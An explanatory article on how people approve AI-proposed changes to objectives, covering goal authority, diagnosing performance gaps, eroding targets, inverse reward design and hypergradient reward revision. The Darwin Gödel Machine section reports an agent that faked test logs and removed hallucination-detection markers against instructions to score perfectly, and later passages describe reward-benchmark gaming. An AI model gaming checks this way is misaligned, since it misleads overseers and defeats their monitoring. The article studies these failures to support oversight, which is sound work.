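# Human approval of AI-proposed changes to objectives

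## What is being revised, and who decides

In human approval of AI-proposed changes to objectives, an AI system compares results with what people wanted, proposes a change to the standard that scores its own work, and presents a case for the change. A person or body with authority then accepts, amends or rejects the proposal. Versions of this arrangement appear in factory planning software and in systems that tune the training of other AI models. The problem of who may set a goal and who may only choose the means is older than AI, and economists and courts have worked on it at length.

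A public agency that decides applications for benefits might use planning software to divide staff time between clearing more files and checking fewer files more carefully. The agency sets how much weight each aim gets. After some months, the software reports that files are moving quickly but appeal panels are overturning too many decisions. It proposes giving speed less weight, and a manager has to decide whether to accept the change.

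Real agencies have this problem even without such software. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by ICIBI, the British inspectorate of borders and immigration, covers June to December 2025. According to a summary by EIN, an immigration-law information service, the backlog kept shrinking while the quality of decisions fell to an "unacceptable level", which inspectors partly blamed on a strong focus on productivity. The NAO, which audits British public spending, also found that faster processing had sometimes lowered quality and moved problems to other parts of the system. EIN reported that 42% of decisions in its sample for the year to May 2025 had significant or fail-grade errors.

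### Strategy, objective and measure of success

The manager needs to know whether the proposal would change the strategy, the objective, or the measure of success. The strategy is the plan or policy chosen to do well on the objective, here the share of staff time that goes to speed. The objective is the stated standard for scoring results, here a formula that weighs speed against thoroughness. The measure of success is how the agency counts results, here what makes a file "on time" and a decision "sound".

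Software could lower the reported error rate in any of three ways. It could move staff hours into checking. It could give thoroughness more weight, which would lead to a different plan. Or it could count an error only when a panel overturns the decision within thirty days, which would lower the reported rate but leave claimants with the same decisions as before.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how much an assessment of performance can depend on the measure used. In GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, an official tells Congress that average completion time has dropped 42%, to 81 days, and that accuracy, counted issue by issue, has reached 93.95%. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, describes mistaken denials and a doubling, since early 2025, in pending requests for a second review.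 Both accounts can be right, because one claim often contains several issues. If errors are independent, a claim with five issues has only about a 73% chance of being entirely correct at that accuracy rate. The doubling is also ambiguous, because deciding a record number of claims will bring more requests for review even if accuracy holds steady.

Figures like these are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for completed deliveries and counts a delivery whenever a driver scans the barcode at the address. A driver can scan a parcel, keep it and still have the delivery counted. Machine learning has the same problem with reward functions, a kind of objective that usually relies on proxies. A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome,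 and training leads the system to do more of what scores highly.

The proposer is the system that generates a revision and the case for it; the approver is the person or body with authority to accept, amend or reject the revision. A proposer may also help set the measure used to judge its revision. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent proposes new components for itself and supplies the criterion for comparing the new version with the old. The surrounding software keeps version records and, for some tasks, requires baseline observations before the agent registers a change. This makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison afterwards, though the agent still chooses the criterion.

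### The example in numbers

Let x be the share of staff time that goes to speed, so that 1 − x goes to thoroughness, and let w be the weight on speed, a number between 0 and 1. The objective is

J(x; w) = w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms build in two plausible features. Each extra hour on one aim adds less than the hour before, and the score collapses as the time for either aim approaches zero.

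The software can find the best share by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change improves the score and the rate of improvement. With only one quantity to adjust, the gradient is a slope, here w/x − (1 − w)/(1 − x). If w is 0.7 and the agency splits its time evenly, the slope is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so moving one percentage point of staff time to speed raises the score by about 0.008. The slope falls as x grows, and the best share is where it reaches zero. There w(1 − x) = (1 − w)x, which simplifies to x = w, so the best share of time for speed equals the weight on speed.

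The present weight is 0.7, so the software gives 70% of staff time to speed. The approver, fully informed about what each balance does to claimants and staff, would choose 0.4. That figure is a stipulation, and neither the manager nor the software knows it at the start. Scoring both plans under both weights gives:

| Share of time on speed | Score with weight 0.7 | Score with weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
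| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.865 |
| 0.4 | −0.795 | −0.673 |

Under each weight, the plan chosen for that weight scores best. Software that searches only for better strategies under the present objective will never recommend a share of 0.4, because 0.4 scores worse under that objective.

Comparing scores also doesn't show which weight is better. The best score under a weight of 0.7 (−0.611) is higher than the best under 0.4 (−0.673), but a weight of 0.99 gives a higher score than either, about −0.056. Software free to pick the weight that gave it the highest score would move towards valuing only speed or only thoroughness. Comparing objectives, and therefore calculating a revised weight, requires an outer standard, which is a higher-level measure or judgement of which objective is better. In this example, the standard is the approver's fully informed judgement. In practice, an agency usually has to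 use some measure of success instead, such as the rate of overturned decisions, and any change to that measure changes how every objective below it is evaluated.

### Why the objective needs a different authority

The closest worked-out precedent is in monetary policy. In *How independent should a central bank be?*, Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, the freedom to set the final aims of policy, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. A central bank has to balance steadier output against steadier inflation, much as the agency has to balance speed against care. Debelle and Fischer argued that the bank should be free to choose its means but should not settle that trade-off for itself.

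Fischer (2017), in *The Independent Bank of England*, defended instrument independence because setting interest rates takes technical judgement, and a specialised institution has more of it. He opposed goal independence on democratic grounds, because goals should reflect society's preferences and unelected officials have no special claim to know them. By the same reasoning, the software's skill at scheduling is a good reason for the agency to let it choose x, but not w, which sets how much delay for one claimant is worth how much risk of error for another.

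Britain's finance minister sets the Bank of England's inflation target. In the United States, the law names only broad aims, and the central bank's own committee judged that 2% inflation matched them. Debelle and Fischer had concluded that this vagueness gave the Federal Reserve considerable goal independence. An agency that tells its software to "balance speed and quality" likewise lets the software set the objective, because the software must decide how much weight to give each.

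A sceptic could also deny that the line between means and ends is firm. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy that rises from operational to tactical to strategic goals, with ideals at the top. The weight w is itself a means to some larger end, such as treating claimants fairly, so the sceptic might leave it to the expert system as well. The best answer seems to be that mistakes in higher-level goals take longer to detect. Chin and colleagues observe that operational choices are often easy to prove wrong, while strategic ones take a long time to disprove. A bad staff rota shows within weeks, but a bad weight leads the system to produce results that score well under that weight, so they look like success by the current standard.

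Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that changing a goal takes the authority of the principal, the person or institution authorised to establish or revise it. A machine may find out what the principal already meant, but no amount of information gives it the authority to change the goal. If the manager always intended 0.4 and somebody typed 0.7, software that changes the value to 0.4 is correcting an error. If the manager did intend 0.7 and now has reason to reconsider, only the manager, or whoever gave the manager the job, can make the change. Li and colleagues leave open whether the principal's own standard is legitimate, so an approval can be properly authorised and still unfair to claimants.

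### Once around the loop

The loop begins when the agency records how long files take and how many decisions panels overturn. The next step is to diagnose the performance gap, which is the difference between the intended and observed results. The gap may come from a poor plan, a wrong weight, a misleading measure or something outside the formula, such as a shortage of trained staff. The software then proposes a revision, along with its evidence and expected effects, and the manager decides whether to approve it. If the manager approves, the agency deploys the new weight, the software recomputes the plan, and monitoring supplies the observations for the next round.

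Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built an approval loop for four simulated lines that sort surgical instruments. A language model turns an operator's request into structured requirements, the system generates up to three candidate strategies, a simulator runs them, and the operator accepts, revises or cancels. The candidates differ in strategy but keep the operator's targets. In one test, the operator asked for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line. All three candidates fell short, and the system asked the operator for revised requirements instead of lowering the target itself.

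In another test, the operator asked the system to prioritize instruments other than scissors, but it recorded the rule as first come, first served. The simulator then evaluated a strategy for an objective nobody had requested. Ko and Lin checked 27 cases for meaning, and 13 failed. An objective can therefore change without any proposal, when the system turns a person's words into a specification. A manager who reviews only explicit proposals would miss the change.

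Many self-improving systems run a similar cycle at a lower level. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the steps as diagnosis, proposal, evaluation, acceptance and incorporation. In one example, an agent notices that it keeps submitting untested patches, so it rewrites its own instructions. The task objective and acceptance criteria stay fixed.

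The deciding step can also be strict without a person. In *AutoRL* (2026), a system that adjusts the training of AI models, three proposer programs analyze the same evidence and debate for at most five rounds. A software orchestrator then approves, rejects or defers the proposal, or asks for more evidence. One proposal removed a penalty for cut-off outputs and kept the penalty for repetition, which changes what the training rewards. The orchestrator also rejected a unanimous recommendation on another setting because results were still improving. However, it lacks the standing that Li and colleagues describe unless a person or institution has given it that standing.

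### Approving each change, approving a range, and being able to stop

The most demanding way for a manager to hold authority over the loop is to approve each revision separately. A less demanding way is to approve a range in advance, such as any weight from 0.6 to 0.8, and delegate the choice within it to the software. That range excludes 0.4, the weight the manager would choose with full information, so the software could never reach it. A range from 0.3 to 0.8 would include 0.4, but also many weights that the manager would reject.

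In the weakest arrangement, revisions take effect unless somebody stops them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction between two user roles. An "approver" can specify beforehand which actions need a sign-off, while an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. An observer who doesn't intervene might agree with the revision, or might not have read the log.

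Staff shortages push organisations down this scale. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) quoted Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying the government no longer had the resources for a human in the loop. He wanted AI tools, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, to do the work "and then report back to us". Rojas was talking about AI work in general, but changes to objectives would need the same scarce reviewers.

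### When an approval counts

Even when a person must approve each revision, they can do so without properly reviewing it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) followed a complaint to the office that a manager in Philadelphia had let a senior employee "blindly" approve hundreds of benefit decisions a day without the required reviews.

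The main question is when a person's approval makes a revised objective that person's own. American law answers a similar question about when someone who approves another person's act becomes responsible for it. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by a person with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under a related rule, described in Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, a principal's consent excuses an agent's breach of duty only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. Applied to an AI that proposes a revision, this rule would require presenting the case against the revision as well as the case for it.

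The legal test fits the agency only in part. Ratification applies to past acts, but a new weight will govern future files, and nobody has full knowledge of those. The law also assumes that the principal has a view for disclosure to inform, while the manager may not form a settled view of the right balance until reading the software's report. Chin and colleagues warn that people who use AI tools for long enough come to defer to them, so a system can encourage bad goals even with a human in the loop.

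A manager could therefore be attentive, know every recorded fact about past cases, and still settle on 0.6 because the report emphasized the downsides of delay. For the new weight to be the manager's own, it seems the manager must at least know that the objective is changing, understand what the change will do, and have a real chance to refuse it or pick another number. The manager should also still stand by the weight after learning what the report left out. That condition is the hardest to check, because the proposer wrote the report.

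## From a performance gap to a diagnosis

Suppose the agency wants 90% of its decisions to pass a quality check, and 72% of them do. The performance gap is 18 percentage points. The size of the gap doesn't show what caused it, and only some of the possible causes call for a new objective.

A trained model will fall short of its objective even if the people who wrote the objective made no mistake. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory to split this shortfall into three errors. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best available solution. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the cases the model will meet. Approximation error arises when the model can't represent the best solution. None of these errors can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if all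 three are zero, and Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none of them is.

### Four causes

The most ordinary cause is poor execution. The software recommends 70% of staff time for speed and 30% for thoroughness, but supervisors under pressure might leave only 15% for thoroughness. With a weight of 0.7, the agency then scores −0.683 instead of the −0.611 it would have scored by following the plan. Evidence that the agency could have scored better under the same objective distinguishes this cause from others. Timesheets would provide that evidence, as would a trial in which one office follows the plan faithfully. If the gap closes there, the agency needs a better rota or more training, and the objective can stay as it is.

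A change in conditions can produce the same 18-point drop even if nobody's work has slipped. Suppose 96% of routine decisions and 60% of complex ones consistently pass the check. If complex files rise from one in six to two in three, the overall pass rate falls from 90% to 72%. Breaking the results down by type of file would show this, because the pass rate for each type holds steady while the overall rate drops. The agency then needs a plan for the new mix, probably with more people who can handle complex files.

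Maier and colleagues give the example of a machine learning model that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. They also point out that a system can change the conditions it operates in, as when a recommendation system alters what its users do. It is therefore worth checking whether conditions changed before or after deployment.

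The measure may also be faulty. For example, the quality checklist might still mark decisions down for lacking a form that the agency has abolished. To find out, the agency needs an independent measurement, such as having experienced caseworkers re-mark a random sample without seeing the original marks. If they pass 89% of the decisions, most of the gap came from the checklist. The remedy is to repair the checklist and recalculate earlier results with it, so that old and new results are comparable. Checking the measure should probably come first, because the other diagnoses rely on it.

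The fourth cause is an objective that omits something or gives it the wrong weight. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers usually discover this. They start with a simple proxy, see the system find an unintended behaviour that scores well, add requirements to the reward function and try again. The evidence for this cause is that the system scores well, the measures pass an independent check, and informed people still reject the results.

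A wrong weight and an omission produce different patterns in people's preferences. If caseworkers consistently prefer plans with more checking than the formula recommends, the weight is probably wrong and can be corrected by changing the number. An omission shows up when two plans do equally well on everything in the formula and people still prefer one of them. The agency's formula counts only speed and thoroughness, so it gives the same score to a plan that calls claimants to three interviews and a plan that calls them to one, if both divide staff time in the same way. Changing w can't fix this, so the agency has to add a term. Both remedies change the objective, so both need the approver's consent. Newer systems such as SAGA and AMARIS, which use language models to write new objectives, automate some of this diagnosis.

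Searching harder for a good plan won't expose a wrong objective. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, modelled an agent that generates variants of its own behaviour and keeps whichever one an evaluator judges closest to a target. When the target is wrong, the agent keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, but its true loss settles at a positive value. Generating more variants only makes it settle sooner. The formula for this loss has the same form as a difference between two of the agency's scores. If the software aims at 0.7 and the right share is 0.4, the loss settles at 0.192, the difference between scores of −0.673 and −0.865 under the approver's weight. In the model, the population as a whole recovers only through natural selection, which acts on real outcomes rather than the evaluator's assessment.

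### When the target moves to meet the result

A gap closes when performance improves, but it also closes when the target falls.

Richard Cyert and James March gave the classic account of moving targets in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They used the term aspiration level for the result that decision makers treat as satisfactory. Below that level, an organisation searches for improvements; above it, the organisation mostly leaves things alone. Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, write the original model as

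A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

where A is the target, P is the organisation's own performance, C is the performance of comparable organisations, and the three weights sum to one. Luo and Shinkle (2024) interpret the weights as the attention an organisation pays to each reference point. A common simplification leaves out the comparison with others:

new target = a × old target + (1 − a) × performance

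If the target starts at 90, performance stays at 72 and a = 0.5, the target falls to 81, then 76.5, then 74.25. The gap shrinks from 18 to 9, 4.5 and 2.25, and after n rounds it is 18 × 0.5ⁿ. A manager who watches only the gap sees it halve every round, although 28 of every 100 decisions still fail the check.

Comparison with others can keep the target above an agency's own performance. If the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and similar agencies stay at 90, the target settles at 81, leaving a gap of 9 to prompt a search. If the other agencies also slip to 72, the target eventually settles at 72 and the gap closes.

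System dynamics, a field that models organisations as feedback loops, calls this pattern eroding goals. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) presents a model of service quality calibrated to a consumer lending centre at a major British bank. Temporary surges in demand interacted with the centre's rules for staffing, overtime and quality targets, which permanently lowered service standards and reduced revenue. The arithmetic above suggests how a temporary problem could have a lasting effect. If a surge holds performance at 72 for three rounds, the target is 74.25 when the surge ends, and staff who then work to the target have no reason to go back to 90. If the agency's software treats the lower figure as the approved goal, each round also adds to goal drift.

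Real organisations follow the formula only loosely. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found in field data that both the previous target and the performance gap affected the next target. Sinha and colleagues tested the original model on 336 simulated battery firms run by teams of MBA students. The weights summed to 0.78 instead of one, and the weight on the old target was negative, at −0.21. The simulation bankrupted teams that repeatedly missed their targets, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that teams therefore retreated from targets that had proved too high. A business game with bankruptcy differs greatly from a benefits office, but the result suggests that managers who face harsh penalties for a gap will be quick to approve a lower target.

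Sometimes they would be right to. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) models managers who keep an option if its payoff meets their target and otherwise pick another at random. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each has a probability q of changing in every period. The best fixed target is 1/(1 + √q), which is about 0.91 when q is 1% and 0.67 when q is 25%. The target falls as q rises because a long search for an excellent option isn't worthwhile if the option will soon stop being excellent.

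But the advice depends on how the organisation states its target. If managers aim to outperform a certain share of their peers, the best share rises with turbulence, from about 9% to 33% for the same two values of q. If they compare themselves with the average, the best target is always to match or beat it.

A good reason to lower a target therefore comes from evidence about what is achievable or worth pursuing, and a shortfall alone is weak evidence of either. In the example of changed conditions, the old standard of work produces 72 with the new mix of files. A manager who lowers the target to 72 for that reason still expects the same quality on each kind of file, though the agency may owe complex claimants better than a 60% pass rate. If the mix hasn't changed, lowering the target to 72 means accepting worse work.

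Under other rules, the target erodes more slowly. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler) moves the target towards the best average performance so far, not the latest result. If an earlier procedure had averaged 86, a target of 90 would drift to 88 and then 87, but never below 86. Organisations may also have a minimum that decision makers will not accept falling below, which *Signposts for Problemistic Search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) calls a survival point. An agency could base its minimum on its legal duties, so that a run of bad results couldn't lower it.

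### When the measurement changes instead

A gap can also close because a person or program changes how the result is measured. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents rewrite their own software, test each new version and keep an archive of working versions to build on. In long sessions, the language model behind the agents sometimes wrote a fake record of passing tests that it had not run.

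The researchers had the system work on this fault. Their software added special markers to the log whenever an agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version could earn 2 points per task, one for a log with no detected imitation and one for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over three coding tasks.

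One version reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector detected nothing even though the fault was still there. A comment in the new code read "Use structured format instead of text markers", which looks like routine tidying. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

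The system tested and archived new versions without human approval. An approver who saw only the scores would have preferred the version that disabled the detector. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, credits the discovery to the archive's traceable record of every change. For the benefits agency, the equivalent would be a proposal to "simplify" the form on which appeal panels record errors. The manager would need to see both the edit and the result of a check that the software could not alter.

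### Correcting the action or questioning the aim

In the 1970s, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organisations, drew a distinction that helps to sort these responses. In single-loop learning, people detect an error and correct their actions but keep the same aims. In double-loop learning, they also ask whether those aims are right. A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 68 degrees works in a single loop, while deciding whether 68 is the right temperature is double-loop learning.

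Fixing the rota is single-loop learning, and reconsidering the weight on speed is double-loop learning. An eroding target is harder to classify, because the goal changes although nobody has questioned it. Argyris and Schön also distinguished the theory people espouse from the theory their behaviour reveals, which they called the theory-in-use. An agency may still announce a target of 90 long after its managers have begun to accept 74.

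Reviewing the objective every time results disappoint would take a lot of work and give the software constant opportunities to propose an easier goal. But software that can only adjust plans will respond to every gap with another plan. A reasonable compromise is to start with the explanations that are easiest to check and to set in advance how many failed corrections should trigger a review of the objective. The software can request that review, but for the reasons Li and colleagues give, it has no authority to decide the outcome.

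### Reading the stated objective as evidence

If the objective may be at fault, it helps to know what its author meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat a written objective as evidence of intent and interpret it in light of the situations its author had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a robot for grass and dirt paths, and rewards it for reaching its destination quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't mention and so, taken literally, gives the robot no reason to avoid. But an objective that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place the engineer considered, so her omission of lava is not evidence that she was indifferent to it.

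Let w̃ stand for the weights as written, w* for the weights as intended, and M̃ for the situations the designer had in mind. The system applies Bayes' rule:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*)

The last term is what the system believed about the designer's intentions before seeing the objective. The term before it is the probability that a designer with intentions w* would write w̃, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

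P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected value, judged by w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. Designers are therefore more likely to write objectives that would have worked well, by their own lights, in the situations they were considering. The number β sets how reliably they manage it.

Suppose the manager could have written either rule A, to decide every file quickly, or rule B, which is the same except that staff slow down for claims from unaccompanied children. The manager wrote A when the agency received no such claims, and the software starts with a 30% probability that the manager would want B. Both rules would have led to identical behaviour at the time, so the manager was equally likely to write A with either intention, and the probability of B stays at 30%.

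If children's claims had been common, the choice of A would have been much stronger evidence of what the manager wanted. Let V be 1 when the rule matches the intention and 0 when it doesn't, with β = 3. A manager who wanted A would have written it with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, and a manager who wanted B would have written A about 5% of the time. The probability that the manager wanted B then drops from 30% to about 2%.

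The software still has to decide how to act while uncertain. Suppose rushing a child's claim is worth 2 if the manager wants A and −3 if the manager wants B, while careful handling is worth 0 either way. With a 30% chance of B, rushing has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so software that maximises expected value would rush. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample plausible objectives and choose the plan with the best worst case, which here means careful handling. That method needs a sensible zero point, because the worst case depends on where each objective's zero is set.

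They tested the idea in a grid world whose training map had no lava and whose test map was 5% lava. Robots that used the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given them no feature that identified lava. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify terrain as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

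Where the gap appears helps to diagnose its cause. If decisions go wrong mainly on children's claims, the written objective gives little guidance and an omission is a likely cause. If they go wrong on routine files that the manager knew well, the written weight is better evidence of intent, and the agency should look harder at execution and measurement. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds that the set of possible true objectives need not match the set of objectives a designer could have written, so the agency's formula may have no place for the missing term. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate objective for each setting and combines these as evidence. The agency's manager could likewise set one weight for routine files and another for complex ones, rather than find a single number that suits both.

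Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. Their model also assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent of one another. A manager under constant pressure to clear a backlog may set the weight on speed too high every time, and the software would then infer that the manager intended the higher weight.

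## Calculating a revision with gradients

When a wrong weight has caused the gap, the software still has to work out which weight to propose. It could try many weights and compare the results, but each trial means running an office under a different plan. It can start with fewer trials by using calculus to estimate, from observations near the present weight, whether a slightly higher or lower weight would do better and how quickly results would change.

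The calculation is a bilevel optimisation, which nests one problem inside another. In the inner problem, the software holds the weight w fixed and finds the share of staff time x that scores best on the objective J(x; w). This best share is written x*(w) because it depends on the weight. The outer problem is to find the weight that maximises V(x*(w)), where V is an outer standard used to rate the resulting plan.

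### The hypergradient

The hypergradient is the rate at which V changes when w changes and the software optimises the plan again. In this example the weight affects V only through the plan, so the chain rule gives

dV/dw = V′(x*) × dx*/dw

Here V′(x*) is the slope of the outer standard at the current best plan, and dx*/dw is how far the best plan moves per unit change in the weight.

To find dx*/dw, write J_x for the slope of the objective as x changes. At the best plan that slope is zero, whatever the weight, so J_x(x*(w); w) = 0 for every w. An expression that stays at zero has a rate of change of zero, which means that

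J_xx × dx*/dw + J_xw = 0

J_xx is the rate at which the slope J_x changes as x changes, and J_xw is the rate at which it changes as w changes with x held still. Rearranging gives

dx*/dw = −J_xw / J_xx

This technique, implicit differentiation, gives how fast the best plan changes with the weight, without needing a formula for the plan. J_xx measures how sharply the objective curves at its peak. For a given J_xw, the sharper the peak, the less the plan moves when the weight changes.

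In the agency example, J_xw = 1/x + 1/(1 − x) and J_xx = −w/x² − (1 − w)/(1 − x)². When w and x are both 0.7, these come to about 4.76 and −4.76, so dx*/dw = 1. That agrees with the earlier solution, x = w.

Suppose the outer standard is V(x) = −(x − 0.4)², which peaks at 0.4, the share a fully informed approver would choose. Its slope is −2(x − 0.4), which is −0.6 at the present plan. The hypergradient is −0.6 × 1 = −0.6, so a lower weight would be better.

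The software then adds the hypergradient times a step size to the weight. With a step size of 0.25, the weight falls by 0.15 to 0.55. The hypergradient at 0.55 is −0.3, so the next step lowers the weight to 0.475. Each step halves the remaining distance to 0.4. With a step size of 1, the weight would drop to 0.1, return to 0.7 and keep alternating between the two.

### Correct arithmetic, wrong standard

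An agency has no access to V, so it might instead rate its plans by the appeals that panels decide within three months. Because the most serious errors take longer than that to discover, this measure would overvalue speed and might peak at 0.6 instead of 0.4.

The hypergradient at 0.7 is then −0.2, and the weight moves to 0.65, then 0.625, and settles at 0.6. Every derivative is correct. By the approver's own standard, the score rises from −0.09 at 0.7 to −0.04 at 0.6, so the first few revisions would seem to confirm the method. But if the agency had started at 0.5, the same calculation would have raised the weight towards 0.6 and lowered the score from −0.01 to −0.04.

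The objective can't be the standard for revising itself either, because its best score keeps rising as the weight moves from 0.7 towards 1. Somebody has to choose the standard, and the gradient then gives its slope.

This problem appears even in simple simulations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise reward functions for simulated robots. These methods search among candidates instead of computing gradients, but most of them rely on a benchmark score to judge the results. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much, which shows that the fault lies in the benchmark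 and not in the training. In another task, a high-scoring robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, rated the policies, though a failure such as hopping instead of walking is easy to recognize.

### Objectives that differ from the standard

Researchers were already using simulated evolution to find reward functions in the early 1990s. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the search a general formal framework. They separated the reward that a learning agent maximises from the fitness by which its designer, or evolution, judges it. The optimal reward is the one that produces the highest expected fitness across the environments the agent may face.

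In Singh and colleagues' main example, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions that assigned different values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of these produced higher fitness than any reward based on hunger alone. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties helped, and some rewards made the agent thirsty much less often but lowered its fitness.

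An objective can therefore serve a standard better by differing from it, which complicates approval. If supervisors always put ten percentage points more staff time into speed than the plan recommends, the real share is w + 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 produces a share of 0.4. A manager who approves 0.3 is correcting for the supervisors' habit and still thinks speed deserves 0.4. If the supervisors start following the plan, the approved weight becomes wrong although nobody's values have changed. The proposal should state which part of a new weight reflects what people want and which part compensates for a fault elsewhere.

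Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidate reward functions grows. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) replaces it with a gradient that the agent follows during its lifetime. The method multiplies the effect of behaviour on the designer's reward, which corresponds to V′(x*), by the effect of the agent's reward function on its behaviour, which corresponds to dx*/dw.

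The researchers tested the method on a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm is never more than six steps away, so a bird that plans six steps ahead gains nothing from a revised reward. Birds with shorter planning horizons did much better once the method began to adjust their rewards. When the researchers gave the birds a map that left out the walls between corridors, a flexible enough reward function eventually made up for that error too, but learning took more than ten times as long.

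*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards For Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) extended the framework to agents that learn by adjusting a policy directly. The method is a form of meta-gradient reinforcement learning, in which a program differentiates through the learner's updates to calculate how a small change in the objective would alter the next update, and how the altered learner would then score on the outer standard. The program can do this before the inner problem has been fully solved.

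This shortcut can badly understate an effect. If the agency's software adjusts x by 0.01 times the slope of J, a unit change in the weight moves the plan by only 0.048 after one update, compared with 1 after full optimisation. The estimated gradient is then about −0.03 instead of −0.6. Following 50 updates recovers roughly 91% of the full response but takes much more computation.

### Gradients for large systems

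In modern reinforcement learning, the plan, or policy, is a neural network with millions of parameters, and the objective may be another network. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the general hypergradient, which has the same structure as the agency's formula plus a term for any direct effect of the objective on the outer standard. J_xx becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of policy parameters, and division by J_xx becomes a matrix inversion. For a policy with 2.6 million parameters, the matrix has about seven trillion entries.

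Gaur and colleagues approximate the hypergradient using only first derivatives. They train two policies. One maximises the objective, and the other maximises the objective minus the outer loss multiplied by a small number, σ. They then calculate how each policy's score responds to changes in the objective, and divide the difference by σ.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) instead uses an inner objective that also rewards randomness in the choice of actions. The best policy then has a known formula: it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value and τ sets how random the choices are. Differentiating this formula avoids the huge matrix, just as knowing that x* = w gives dx*/dw = 1. The result is exact only if the network can represent the ideal policy.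 Ignoring logarithmic factors, making the error tolerance ten times stricter raises the paper's bound on the number of samples 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for Gaur and colleagues' method.

Saxena and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated cheetah. The outer standard was agreement with a teacher who compared pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour. The learned reward gives each clip a total, R, and the method assumes that the teacher prefers clip a to clip b with probability

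exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

The problem is bilevel because the reward shapes the policy, and the reward is evaluated using the teacher's answers about clips the policy produces. Each run allowed 500 comparisons over 500,000 time steps. Over five runs per task, the new method scored higher on average than Gaur and colleagues' method on both robots.

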